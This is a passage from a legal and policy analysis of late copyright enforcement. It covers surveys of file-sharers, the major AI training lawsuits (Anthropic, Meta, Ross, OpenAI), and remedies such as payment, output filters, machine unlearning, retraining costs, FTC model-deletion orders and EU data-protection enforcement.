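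Depoorter thinks some of the costs fall on people other than copyright owners. When the law is unclear, some careful people give up uses that a court would have allowed. For example, an artist may avoid quoting an older work.

### What students said about file-sharing

Record companies acted quickly against Napster but did not start suing ordinary users until September 2003. By then many young people had been downloading music for years, so those lawsuits are a reasonable example of late enforcement.

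*Norms and Enforcement* (Depoorter and Vanneste 2006), the earliest of several studies by Depoorter and co-authors, found that tougher enforcement strengthened experienced file-sharers' belief that copying should be legal and led to more downloading whenever enforcement paused. People who had never shared files did not turn against copyright, although hearing about enforcement made them more likely to think that everyone else was downloading.

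Depoorter's theory predicts this contrast, since only people who had become used to the practice had something to lose. But the file-sharers may have cared less about copyright before they downloaded a song, which would produce the same contrast.

*Copyright Backlash* (Depoorter, Van Hiel and Vanneste, 2011) surveyed 404 students aged 18 to 24, all of whom had already downloaded illegally. Severe penalties discouraged downloading slightly but increased resentment of copyright, especially among those who had downloaded most. Students who read about severe penalties also planned to download more in future than those who read about moderate ones.

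Depoorter and Van Hiel (2015), in *Copyright Alert Enforcement*, then tested whether gentler enforcement would avoid this reaction. They questioned 455 students between 2011 and 2015 in three steps:

1. The students reported what they had downloaded, how wrong they thought it was, and how likely they were to be caught.
2. Each student read a newspaper report, assigned at random, about one kind of enforcement. Some read about a woman who owed $1.5 million for sharing 24 songs. Others read about the record industry's letters demanding settlements, about companies that sued downloaders for profit, or about a newer system in which internet providers mainly sent warnings.
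3. The students imagined that new software had made it almost impossible to catch them, and said how much they would download.

Students rated whether enforcement would make them download more once they were safe, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 9 ("very much so"). Those who had read about the $1.5 million award averaged 4.45, and those who had read about the warnings averaged 3.84. The difference fits the theory that harsh penalties provoke people, but it is small, and both averages are below the middle of the scale.

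Students thought the warnings only slightly fairer than the letters demanding settlements, and Depoorter and Van Hiel suspect that the students disliked having their internet use watched. Opinions about downloading itself had also changed little, despite a decade of lawsuits and publicity. Asked how wrong it was on a scale up to 9, one group of students gave an average rating of 4.86 in 2003, and another gave 4.08 in 2014.

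Other research is less discouraging about late enforcement. In an experiment by Feldman and Nadler (2005), legal and informal copyright penalties influenced how people saw file-sharing. The law may therefore change what people regard as normal, as well as provoke them.

### What people say and what they do

Depoorter and Van Hiel acknowledge that their study does not measure real behaviour. Students could not download music illegally in a laboratory, so they described what they would do in an imaginary situation, where they risked nothing by sounding defiant.

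Evidence from France suggests that people who resent a rule may still obey it in practice, or at least buy more music. In 2009 the French government introduced warnings for downloaders and threatened to cut off internet access for those who continued. Depoorter and Van Hiel cite research by Brett Danaher and colleagues, who found that awareness of the French system raised iTunes sales by 22.5% for songs and 25% for albums.

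A Swedish law against file-sharing, also from 2009, had less effect. File-sharing dipped briefly and then recovered, and researchers at Lund University found that the law had not changed public opinion, according to the news site The Local. The results show that hostile attitudes can accompany either outcome, but not which country's method works better, because the researchers measured different things.

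The file-sharing experiments also varied how harsh enforcement was, but not how late it came. A direct test of delay would keep the offence and penalty the same. One group would read that authors sued an AI company in its first year, a second that they waited ten years, and a third that they waited ten years but had announced at the start that they would sue. If the second group thought the lawsuit much less fair than the others did, delay would be the likely cause, and a clear warning would be a remedy.

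### Has the public accepted AI training?

Authors and publishers have not accepted unlicensed training as normal, since they were still filing lawsuits four years after ChatGPT's release. The wider public's view is less clear. The popularity of chatbots is weak evidence that the public approves of unlicensed training, because users usually know little about the training data.

Holland's results suggest that people may judge a practice differently from its remedy. Someone could say that developers should have asked authors for permission, but also that a court should not take away a chatbot that millions of people use for work. A poll that asked only about permission would seem to show strong support for enforcement, and one that asked only about removing the chatbot would seem to show that the public had accepted the copying.

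Her survey also suggests that AI developers would get less sympathy than street vendors did, because the developers are rich companies. They would have a better chance of public support if they drew attention to the students and small businesses that depend on them, as Airbnb did with its hosts. To find out whether tolerance had changed anyone's mind, pollsters would have to ask similar people the same question over several years, as Depoorter and Van Hiel did with students.

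Even a reliable measure of opinion would be little help in predicting whether a ruling against a developer would work. Individual file-sharers could defy the record industry, but an order against a developer, like the one against Napster, needs only one company to comply. Users' resentment would matter more if they had already downloaded the model.

These surveys also don't measure whether people see the courts as legitimate. The students judged the record industry's tactics, and the voters in Bogotá judged candidates for mayor. People who think a ruling is unfair may still accept that the judges had the right to make it.

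## AI training on copyrighted works

Novelists and newspapers sued OpenAI soon after ChatGPT appeared, so developers would gain little by arguing that the plaintiffs waited too long. Delay may still have helped developers indirectly, because unlicensed training became the usual way to build a language model while courts were considering whether it was legal. Developers have done well so far, perhaps because the practice has grown so large that judges and governments are reluctant to impose a remedy, or perhaps because American copyright law favoured this kind of copying all along, in which case a ruling in 2019 would have come out the same way.

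### From university research to commercial products

Lee (2025), in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, traces training on copyrighted works to universities. After decades of work, researchers there discovered "scaling", meaning that models improved when trained on larger and more varied datasets. Many of these datasets contained copyrighted works, and AI companies later adopted the method. Lee, a law professor who thinks training can be fair use, wants judges to consider this history because he believes it shows that developers copy works to create a new technology, a different purpose from that of the original works.

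BookCorpus is one example of a dataset that moved from research to business. Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT compiled it in 2015 from about 11,000 books that unpublished authors had posted free on the website Smashwords. Google used it to make its software sound more conversational, and OpenAI trained its first GPT model on it in 2018. The Authors Guild criticised Google's use when The Guardian reported it in 2016, but no lawsuit followed at the time.

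That silence is poor evidence of consent, because few authors knew about the dataset and they could not have won much by suing a university research group. As with search engines, tolerating one use would not have meant consenting to another.

The lawsuits began in 2020, when Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a legal search start-up. Visual artists sued the makers of image generators in January 2023, and novelists sued OpenAI and Meta that summer. By June 2025, according to Publishers Weekly's *Federal judge rules AI training is fair use in Anthropic copyright case*, training AI on copyrighted works had become standard across the technology industry, despite loud condemnation from the book business.

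### Bartz v. Anthropic

American judges decide fair use case by case. They weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. The first factor favours a "transformative" use, one that serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in August 2024, according to PPC Land's *Court finds fair use in AI training but rejects piracy defense*. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and had later bought and scanned printed ones. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on each kind of copying separately. Barry Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025) reproduces the judge's own summary:

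- Training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair.
- Scanning the printed books was fair, because Anthropic only replaced each paper copy with a digital one.
- Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair.

The first ruling was easier because the authors had not accused Claude of giving users copies of their books. On the third, Alsup pointed out that Anthropic kept pirated copies even after deciding never to train on them again, in a passage quoted in *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). He also suggested that downloading a pirated book would be unlawful even if the developer immediately trained on it and then deleted it.

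Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025, before a trial over the pirated library. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets out the terms. Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for 482,460 books, or about $3,000 each, and destroys its pirated copies of them. The copyright owners give up their claims over past copying but keep any claims about Claude's output and about anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025.

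Some authors asked the court for further remedies, including the deletion of Anthropic's models and a licensing scheme. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, replied that these requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic had stated that none of its commercially released models had been trained on the two pirate libraries. Several objectors have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

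The delay helped the authors in one respect, because Anthropic could not have paid $1.5 billion in 2021, when it was a new company and began downloading the books. By September 2025, it could raise $13 billion from investors in a single round.

The scale of the copying probably helped Anthropic. At the legal maximum of $150,000 a book, it would have owed about $72 billion. The order notes courts' concern that very large awards of this kind might be unconstitutional, so such a verdict might not have survived an appeal. A developer that copies hundreds of thousands of books may therefore pay less per book than one that copies only a few.

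Copyright owners were not paid for most of the copying. The settlement covers only books registered with the Copyright Office in time, and its $1.5 billion averages about $214 for each of the seven million files. Many of those files were duplicates, and owners of books left off the list can still sue. But if few of them do, copying without permission will have cost well below $3,000 a book.

The settlement also left the ruling on training untested. Silicon Canals notes that the ruling remains a single trial court's decision, which other judges are free to reject. Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* presents rights holders' view that Alsup neglected the effect on the market.

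### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Two days after Alsup's decision, another judge in the same district, Vince Chhabria, made that effect central to his analysis. Richard Kadrey and twelve other authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative, but he proposed a new way it could harm authors, called market dilution.

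Suppose a novelist sells 5,000 copies of her romances a year, and people use a language model to write thousands of cheap ones. If those books attract a fifth of her readers, she loses 1,000 sales, although none of the new books contains a sentence of hers. Copyright law would ordinarily ignore that loss, since anyone may write a romance. Chhabria would count it, because the developer copied existing novels to build the model that produced the new ones. He thought developers would therefore generally need to pay for training material.

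Meta still won, because the authors had barely argued the point and had offered no useful evidence of lost sales. Neither side's experts could get Llama to reproduce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books.

The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed a similar theory in its May 2025 report, while conceding that this was "uncharted territory". The Justice Department replies that copyright protects an author's expression, not a genre. As a teenager, it notes, Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and on Chhabria's reasoning she would have owed him money for everything she published later. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the theory depends on volume and Didion could not write thousands of books a week.

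If other judges accept market dilution, waiting could strengthen the authors' case. Kadrey's lawyers had little evidence in 2025 because the harm was new, and the film studios that sued Sony had the same difficulty. Authors who sue after several more years of machine-written books will have sales figures to compare, if the harm is real.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence built a search engine that answered legal questions by finding passages in court judgments. To train it, Ross paid a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with a question and several passages that answered it well or badly. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short statements of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors write for its Westlaw service. Thomson Reuters says it had refused Ross a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*.

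In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left most of the dispute over Ross's use of Westlaw headnotes for a jury. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) he changed his mind, ruling that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use. He counted against Ross both its aim of competing with Westlaw and the harm to a possible market for AI training data.

The Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' copyright win over Ross Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used Westlaw's headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw did,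 and had advertised itself as a direct alternative at similar prices.

In March 2026, Ross told the appeals court that the government "heavily relies on AI models" and that fair use was essential to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). The judges ruled against it anyway. The case is only a weak test of how courts respond to entrenchment. Ross had already gone out of business, so nobody stood to lose a product, and the government relied on other companies' models.

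Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that Ross's software only retrieved existing text and that the court stressed the case did not involve generative AI. Madigan (2026), writing for rights holders in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, expects the decision to matter in generative AI cases too. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of "merger", the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. A chatbot that can summarise the news for a newspaper's readers looks more like Ross than one that helps someone write a letter.

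### New York Times v. OpenAI

The newspaper's case is now grouped with others before Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York. Both sides have asked him to decide the main questions without a trial. He had not ruled by early November 2026, nearly three years after the newspaper sued.

OpenAI argues that its copying was transformative and that ChatGPT almost never repeats articles. Its expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000, although at the same rate a billion chats would contain 1,200. The publishers reply that neither the training nor ChatGPT's fetching of articles to answer questions is fair use. The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, considers the training probably fair use and the reproduction of fetched pages probably not, Rijo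 reports.

According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers also deny giving an implied licence, which is permission that a court infers from an owner's behaviour. Of the issues in the case, this one bears most directly on the legal effect of years of tolerance. An implied licence would help OpenAI mainly with copying before the end of 2023, since permission is hard to infer from someone who is suing.

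Lee calculates the possible damages from the newspaper's claim to own about ten million registered works. They would total $7.5 billion at $750 a work, $300 billion at $30,000, and $1.5 trillion at $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in September 2025, so the largest award would bankrupt it.

These totals treat every article as a separate work, but the law counts the parts of a compilation as one work. If the judge treated each day's newspaper as a single work containing 200 articles, ten million articles would make 50,000 works, and the range would fall to between $37.5 million and $7.5 billion. A finding of infringement would therefore not necessarily ruin OpenAI, and arguments against such a finding that use the largest figure rely on a contested way of counting.

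The newspaper also wants the court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models.

### Where existing use does the arguing

On 1 September 2026 the US Department of Justice supported OpenAI in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). Much of the statement is ordinary copyright argument, but it begins with the consequences of ruling against developers. The department argues that the armed forces and intelligence agencies need AI, that foreign competitors who ignore American copyright would gain an advantage, and that licence fees might favour the largest technology companies. It also notes that people already use the models, both at The New York Times and elsewhere. A former physics teacher, for example, used one to challenge the newspaper's reporting on data centres.

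The department's argument from existing use is the one that depends on entrenchment, because it needed years of unlicensed training. In 2019, nobody at The New York Times was editing articles with a language model. The department could already have argued then that training is transformative, although a judge would have had only crude models to look at. It could also have made the national security argument, which is mainly about the future.

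Fair use law can let a developer benefit from public dependence on its model without pleading reliance. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court said that judges assessing the copying's effect on the market may consider its public benefits. Those benefits look larger as more people use the model.

But the relevant benefit is what would be lost if developers had to pay. If they could afford licences, users would keep most of what they have now, and authors would receive the fees. The case for excusing payment therefore depends heavily on whether licensing is feasible. The department expressly takes no position on that, and claims only that compulsory fees would slow innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage.

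The department also does not claim that OpenAI relied on official tolerance, and it states that the government did not authorise or consent to the copying. That statement concerns a law protecting companies that infringe copyright on the government's behalf, but it would also make it awkward for OpenAI to argue that officials had led it to believe the copying was allowed.

Chhabria had already dismissed as ridiculous the suggestion that a ruling for authors would stop the technology. He reasoned that if developers needed the books as badly as they said, they would find a way to pay for them.

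### Everyone waits for someone else

In July 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a critic of AI companies, chaired a Senate hearing titled "Too Big to Prosecute?", which reflected a suspicion that the companies had outgrown the law. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Lee (2025) noted that China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030 and advised Congress to wait until the courts had resolved the pending cases.

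Lee said that training might not be fair use if a developer let its model routinely reproduce the works it had copied. He preferred Chhabria's approach to pirated books, in which piracy can count against a developer without deciding the case. His advice to wait has a sound basis, because waiting lets judges study actual models and sales.

The Justice Department told a court in New York that any wholesale rewriting of copyright for AI belongs to elected representatives. In its March 2026 policy framework, the White House encouraged Congress to consider ways for owners to license their works collectively, but suggested that such a law should leave it to the courts to decide when developers need a licence. Training continues while these questions remain unsettled, and each new model adds to the number of people who would lose from a strict ruling.

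Views within the government have also differed. The Copyright Office's 2025 report concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, and recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for the time being. President Trump dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after it published the report, and she is challenging her removal. The Justice Department now says her view of market harm deserves no deference, citing *Loper Bright*.

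In December 2024 the British government proposed to let AI developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out, and called this its preferred option. Musicians and authors campaigned against the plan, and in its March 2026 report the government no longer had a preferred option. Organised copyright owners can therefore still influence legislators after a practice has spread. Their success may have limited effect, because most of the leading developers train their models abroad. In 2025 Getty Images, which licenses photographs, dropped its claim over training during a London trial against the image-generator company Stability AI because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain.

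### Paying after the fact

Copyright owners have sold licences to AI companies since at least July 2023, when the Associated Press made an agreement with OpenAI. News Corp followed in May 2024 with a five-year deal reportedly worth more than $250 million. The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025 while suing OpenAI. HarperCollins offered some of its non-fiction authors $2,500 a book, half of a $5,000 fee, for a three-year licence.

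These deals show that a developer can start paying years after it started copying, but they are weaker evidence that the law requires payment. The Justice Department points out that developers would buy some licences even if training were fair use, because they want paywalled articles and breaking news. A company may also pay partly to avoid being sued.

The music business offers a clearer example of a late correction. Universal Music sued Udio, which generates songs on request, in June 2024. They settled in October 2025, and Udio paid compensation and agreed to build a new service on licensed music. Udio also stopped customers from downloading songs they had already made, then reopened downloads for 48 hours after they complained. The late settlement also hurt users who had done nothing wrong.

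Price is a bigger obstacle for books. At $5,000 each, licences for the 482,460 books in the Anthropic settlement would have cost about $2.4 billion. Licences for seven million books would have cost $35 billion, even if someone could find all the owners. A developer could reduce the bill by choosing fewer books, negotiating a bulk discount, or paying through an organisation that represents many authors. Nobody yet knows how good models would be, or how cheap licences would become, if every developer had to buy them.

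Early enforcement could also have been harmful. At HarperCollins's price, the Toronto researchers would have owed $55 million for BookCorpus. They would probably have abandoned the project unless owners had charged much less for research. A strict rule in 2015 might have protected novelists but hindered work that few people then considered a threat to them.

### Delay or the law?

If delay explained the developers' success, one would expect later rulings to be generally more favourable to them than earlier ones, and judges to emphasise what users would lose from a ruling against the developers. If the law explained it, results should depend on what each company copied and why.

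So far, existing law explains the rulings better than deference to entrenched practices does. Alsup treated bought and pirated books differently, although Anthropic's customers depended on its products either way. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs lacked evidence, and invited better-prepared authors to try again. Bibas became stricter between 2023 and 2025, while AI was spreading through the legal profession. Alsup and Chhabria also drew on decisions older than ChatGPT, including a 2015 ruling that let Google scan whole books to make them searchable.

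The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because a technology's success can influence how a judge sees its purpose. Alsup wrote that this one was "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". He could hardly have written that in 2019, when language models produced a few plausible paragraphs before becoming incoherent. But authors suing then would have had almost no evidence of harm, so an early case might have failed.

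Delay seems to matter more for the remedy. Judges have not yet had to decide whether to order a popular language model withdrawn because of how its developer trained it. *Bartz* settled, the *Kadrey* plaintiffs lost, and Ross had no customers left. The Justice Department is already urging Judge Stein to keep any order narrow, and its argument gets stronger as more people use the models.

His ruling could help show which explanation is right. If he follows the Google Books decision and finds the training fair, he could plausibly have ruled the same way before ChatGPT existed. If he finds that OpenAI infringed but refuses to order the models destroyed because so many people use them, the years of litigation will have changed what the newspaper can win.

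## What it takes to undo a trained model

If Judge Stein finds that OpenAI infringed The New York Times's copyright, he could choose a much milder remedy than destroying its models.

| Remedy, mildest first | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Nothing | The data and the model | Whatever the parties agree or the court awards |
| Output filter | Most word-for-word copying that users would see | Everything in the weights | Low |
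| Deleting the dataset | The stored copies | The trained model | Low, unless the developer needs the data again |
| Machine unlearning | Part of the data's influence | Traces that others can sometimes recover | A small fraction of retraining, plus some lost ability |
| Retraining without the data | Nearly all of the influence | Similar material from other sources, and old copies of the model | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model |
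| Destroying the model | The developer's own copies | Copies that others downloaded, and models trained on its output | A replacement, and lost sales until it is ready |

### Payment, filters and deleting the data

Payment suits an author who complains of lost income. The *Bartz* settlement, for example, paid authors and left Claude on sale. But payment does little for someone who wants a developer to delete the medical history it scraped.

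In *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases* (Communications of the ACM), the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson thought that Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft might be able to afford very large licence fees but that many start-ups and non-profit developers could not. The Authors Guild favours collective licensing, but Samuelson doubted that a court could order it because no existing organisation has permission from every copyright owner. She still discussed it as a possible compromise in a 2025 conference lecture, *Generative AI*.

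An output filter compares what the model writes with a list of protected text and blocks close matches. In a January 2025 agreement with music publishers who were suing it, Anthropic agreed to keep the filters that stop Claude from reproducing song lyrics and to apply them to new models. Filters can miss a close paraphrase, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the model without a filter.

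Deleting the dataset stops the developer from training its next model on it, but the current model still works without the data. The dataset may also belong to someone else. Stability AI trained its image generator on a list of links compiled by LAION, a German non-profit, so an order against Stability AI alone would leave the list online.

### How unlearning works

The goal of unlearning is to produce a model that behaves as though the developer had never trained it on the disputed data. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) distinguishes exact methods, which are designed to guarantee this, from approximate ones, whose results researchers can only check by testing.

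The simplest exact way to remove data from a trained model is to retrain it from scratch on everything else. A cheaper method has to be set up before training. The developer divides its data into, say, ten parts called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. To remove one book, it retrains only the model whose shard contained the book, at about a tenth of the cost of retraining all ten.

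The saving disappears quickly as the number of deletions grows. Deleting ten books scattered at random affects, on average, 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5 of the ten shards. Deleting a hundred will almost certainly affect all ten, and the *Bartz* settlement covered 482,460 books. *SoK* (2026) explains that using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion but leaves more models to train and store. Each model also learns from less data, a serious drawback for language models because they improve with scale. The developer also has to choose this design before training, so it doesn't help with a model that already exists.

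Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model. Let F be the model's error on the text to forget and K its error on a sample of the text to keep. Ordinary training lowers both. Gradient ascent runs the process backwards for the unwanted text, raising F, and developers usually combine it with more ordinary training to hold K down. In effect they minimise

K − λF

where λ sets how hard they push the model to forget. If λ is too small, the text survives. If it is too large, the model loses abilities that nobody objected to. Other methods train the model on invented facts in place of the real ones.

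Unlearning methods were much faster than retraining in tests on small image classifiers. On one dataset, *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) reports 701 seconds for retraining, 60 seconds for its own method and about 8 seconds for the fastest alternative. The timings are rough because other jobs were running on the same chip, and small image models are a poor guide to how the methods would perform on a language model.

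### Whether the data's influence really goes

Making a model forget some facts also damages its other knowledge. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) used gradient ascent to make an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model forget a set of facts. The model's accuracy on those facts fell from 92% to 47%, but its accuracy on unrelated facts also fell, from 92% to 79%. It lost about 2.8 points on unrelated facts for every 10 points it lost on the facts it was meant to forget. A method based on invented facts lost 13 points for every 10.

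Even the 47% may overstate what the model forgot. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that a method can pass the usual benchmarks by only suppressing answers, leaving the knowledge open to extraction. These benchmarks can also miss damage to closely related, harmless knowledge.

To test whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it, researchers can make a model unlearn two sets of facts, reteach it the first set, and test it on the second. If the model recovers the second set without being retaught it, the unlearning only hid it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger that found recovery rates above 88% after relearning.

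A model can also regain removed material by accident. Further training on harmless, unrelated text sometimes brings back what the developer removed, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this to similar sentence structure in the new and removed text. Customers often train a bought model further on their own documents, so a customer could undo a court-ordered deletion without knowing it had happened.

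*TRACE* (2026) compared approximate unlearning with retraining, using an attack that tries to reconstruct the removed texts word for word. After approximate unlearning, the attack recovered 51% of the texts with access to the model's weights and 27.5% without it. After retraining, it recovered 5%. The attack uses the old model as well as the new one, so even a perfect replacement offers less protection if old copies are still in circulation.

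How much this matters depends on the legal complaint. A publisher that objects to ChatGPT reciting its articles might accept suppression backed by a filter. Someone who wants their address removed from a model has much more reason to worry about the 27.5%.

### The FTC's deletion orders

The FTC has obtained most of the known model deletion orders. Rebecca Slaughter, then a commissioner, argued that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm built with it (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024).

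The first order, in 2019, was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had deceptively collected Facebook users' data. The company had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it, but it was already bankrupt. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, agreed to delete face-recognition models it had trained on its users' pictures. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled in 2022 over an app that had collected information from children without their parents' permission. It paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data and the models it had built from it.

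The 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further because the complaint was mainly about the company's use of AI. Its facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and agreed to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them.

The FTC did not publish the sizes of these models, but they were certainly tiny by current standards. ArcFace, a leading face-recognition network from Everalbum's time, had about 65 million weights. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion, more than 6,000 times as many. None of the four orders took away a product that thousands of other businesses had built on, so they are weak precedents for destroying a popular language model.

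They also did little to test the FTC's legal authority. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers in private practice, point out that the agency can often get settlement terms that a court might not have granted.

Since 2025 the remedy has gone out of favour. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that a January 2025 executive order directed agencies to review earlier actions that conflicted with the new administration's AI policy. The FTC later set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. Mondaq reports that the FTC no longer thought potential misuse, without evidence of fraud or real harm to consumers, justified such a broad ban.

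In March 2026 FTC Commissioner Mark Meador described deletion as among "the more extreme measures" but kept every option open (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required neither payment nor deletion. In 2014 OkCupid had given about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company.

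Clarifai deleted the photos anyway, along with the models it had trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that the FTC had not accused the company of wrongdoing. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that some Democrats had complained that the settlement was too weak, so political pressure may have prompted the deletion, which the FTC did not ask for. But the deletion came twelve years after the transfer. Any model that Clarifai trained soon after 2014 would have been obsolete by then, so it was easy to give up, and deleting it did little for the people in the photos.

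### Destruction as a copyright remedy

American copyright law has long let judges order the destruction of infringing copies and the materials used to make them. Samuelson found that four of the first 16 lawsuits over generative AI explicitly asked for this. She is more sympathetic to developers than many rights holders are, and thought Ross's fair use defence was persuasive before it failed.

She sees several obstacles to having a model destroyed. The model may be lawful even if the copying was not, because courts have so far declined to hold a later product unlawful just for relying on an earlier infringing copy. Judges also have discretion over whether to order destruction, and might refuse because the training data included lawful material, the developer had invested heavily, or the public would suffer.

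The last two considerations, the public's loss and the developer's investment, grow the longer a case lasts. It is reasonable to count the public's loss, but the investment is a sunk cost, and counting it would reward a developer that kept spending after the first lawsuit.

Even modest requests can fail if they are vague. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to bar Anthropic from training future models on the music publishers' lyrics, partly because the proposed order's scope was unclear, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*.

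### European data protection

European regulators have the clearest written power to order a model's deletion. The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 in response to questions from Ireland's regulator, covers models trained on unlawfully processed personal data. Under the opinion, the consequences depend on whether the model still contains such data. The board treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, directly or through ordinary queries, is insignificant.

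If a developer trains a model on personal data unlawfully but makes the model anonymous before putting it to use, the breach should not affect the model's later operation. If personal data remain in the model, regulators have to judge case by case whether the breach makes the later use unlawful too. A second company that adopts the model should appropriately check how the developer trained it. Regulators can impose a fine, temporarily limit the processing, or order part of the dataset deleted. If that is not possible, they can order the whole dataset or the model deleted, provided this is proportionate.

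The opinion gives developers a strong reason to make unlearning work. On the evidence so far, approximate methods might not be enough, since a model hardly meets the board's standard if researchers can reconstruct a quarter of the removed texts from it. The proportionality requirement also favours developers that have had time to grow, because deleting their models affects more people each year.

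Italy's data protection authority started investigating ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release, and briefly blocked it. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine after finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The authority also ordered a public information campaign, but did not tell OpenAI to delete or retrain anything.

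On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the Italian data protection authority's whole decision against OpenAI. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged breaches, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). Under EU rules, the regulator in the country of a company's main European establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI established itself in Ireland in February 2024, while the Italian investigation was still under way. A regulator that starts investigating early can therefore still lose jurisdiction before it finishes.

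Enforcement against Clearview AI failed in a different way. The American company scraped billions of photographs from the web and sells police forces a tool that searches them by face. Newspapers exposed it in January 2020. Between 2022 and 2024, Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million. France added €5.2 million when Clearview ignored an order to delete French residents' data, bringing the total to nearly €96 million. Clearview has no office in the EU, maintains that EU law does not apply to it, and kept operating. The regulators acted within a few years and on strong grounds, but they had no local assets to seize or local service to shut down.

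### What retraining a leading model would cost

Suppose a court orders a developer to retrain its leading model without some disputed data. No company publishes all the relevant figures, so this example uses figures from two. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million training its model Grok 4, using 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would take about 51 days on 200,000 such chips. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), or about $183 million a day.

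| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Retraining one leading model | $0.49 billion |
| The *Bartz* settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Revenue lost if the developer sold nothing for 51 days | $9.3 billion |
| Customers' loss over 51 days, if the service was worth 20% more to them than they paid and they had no substitute | $1.9 billion |

Retraining is the smallest item, at about a third of the settlement. The 20% is only an assumption, and a firm whose main product stopped working could lose far more.

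Retraining also costs much less than developing the model did. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only about a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 went on the final training of released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, and a developer that already knows what works doesn't need to repeat them.

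*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls retraining computationally infeasible in most cases. That is true for small companies, and for large ones that would have to retrain every time someone asked for a deletion. But Anthropic could afford to retrain once, since by Mowshowitz's account it had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public.

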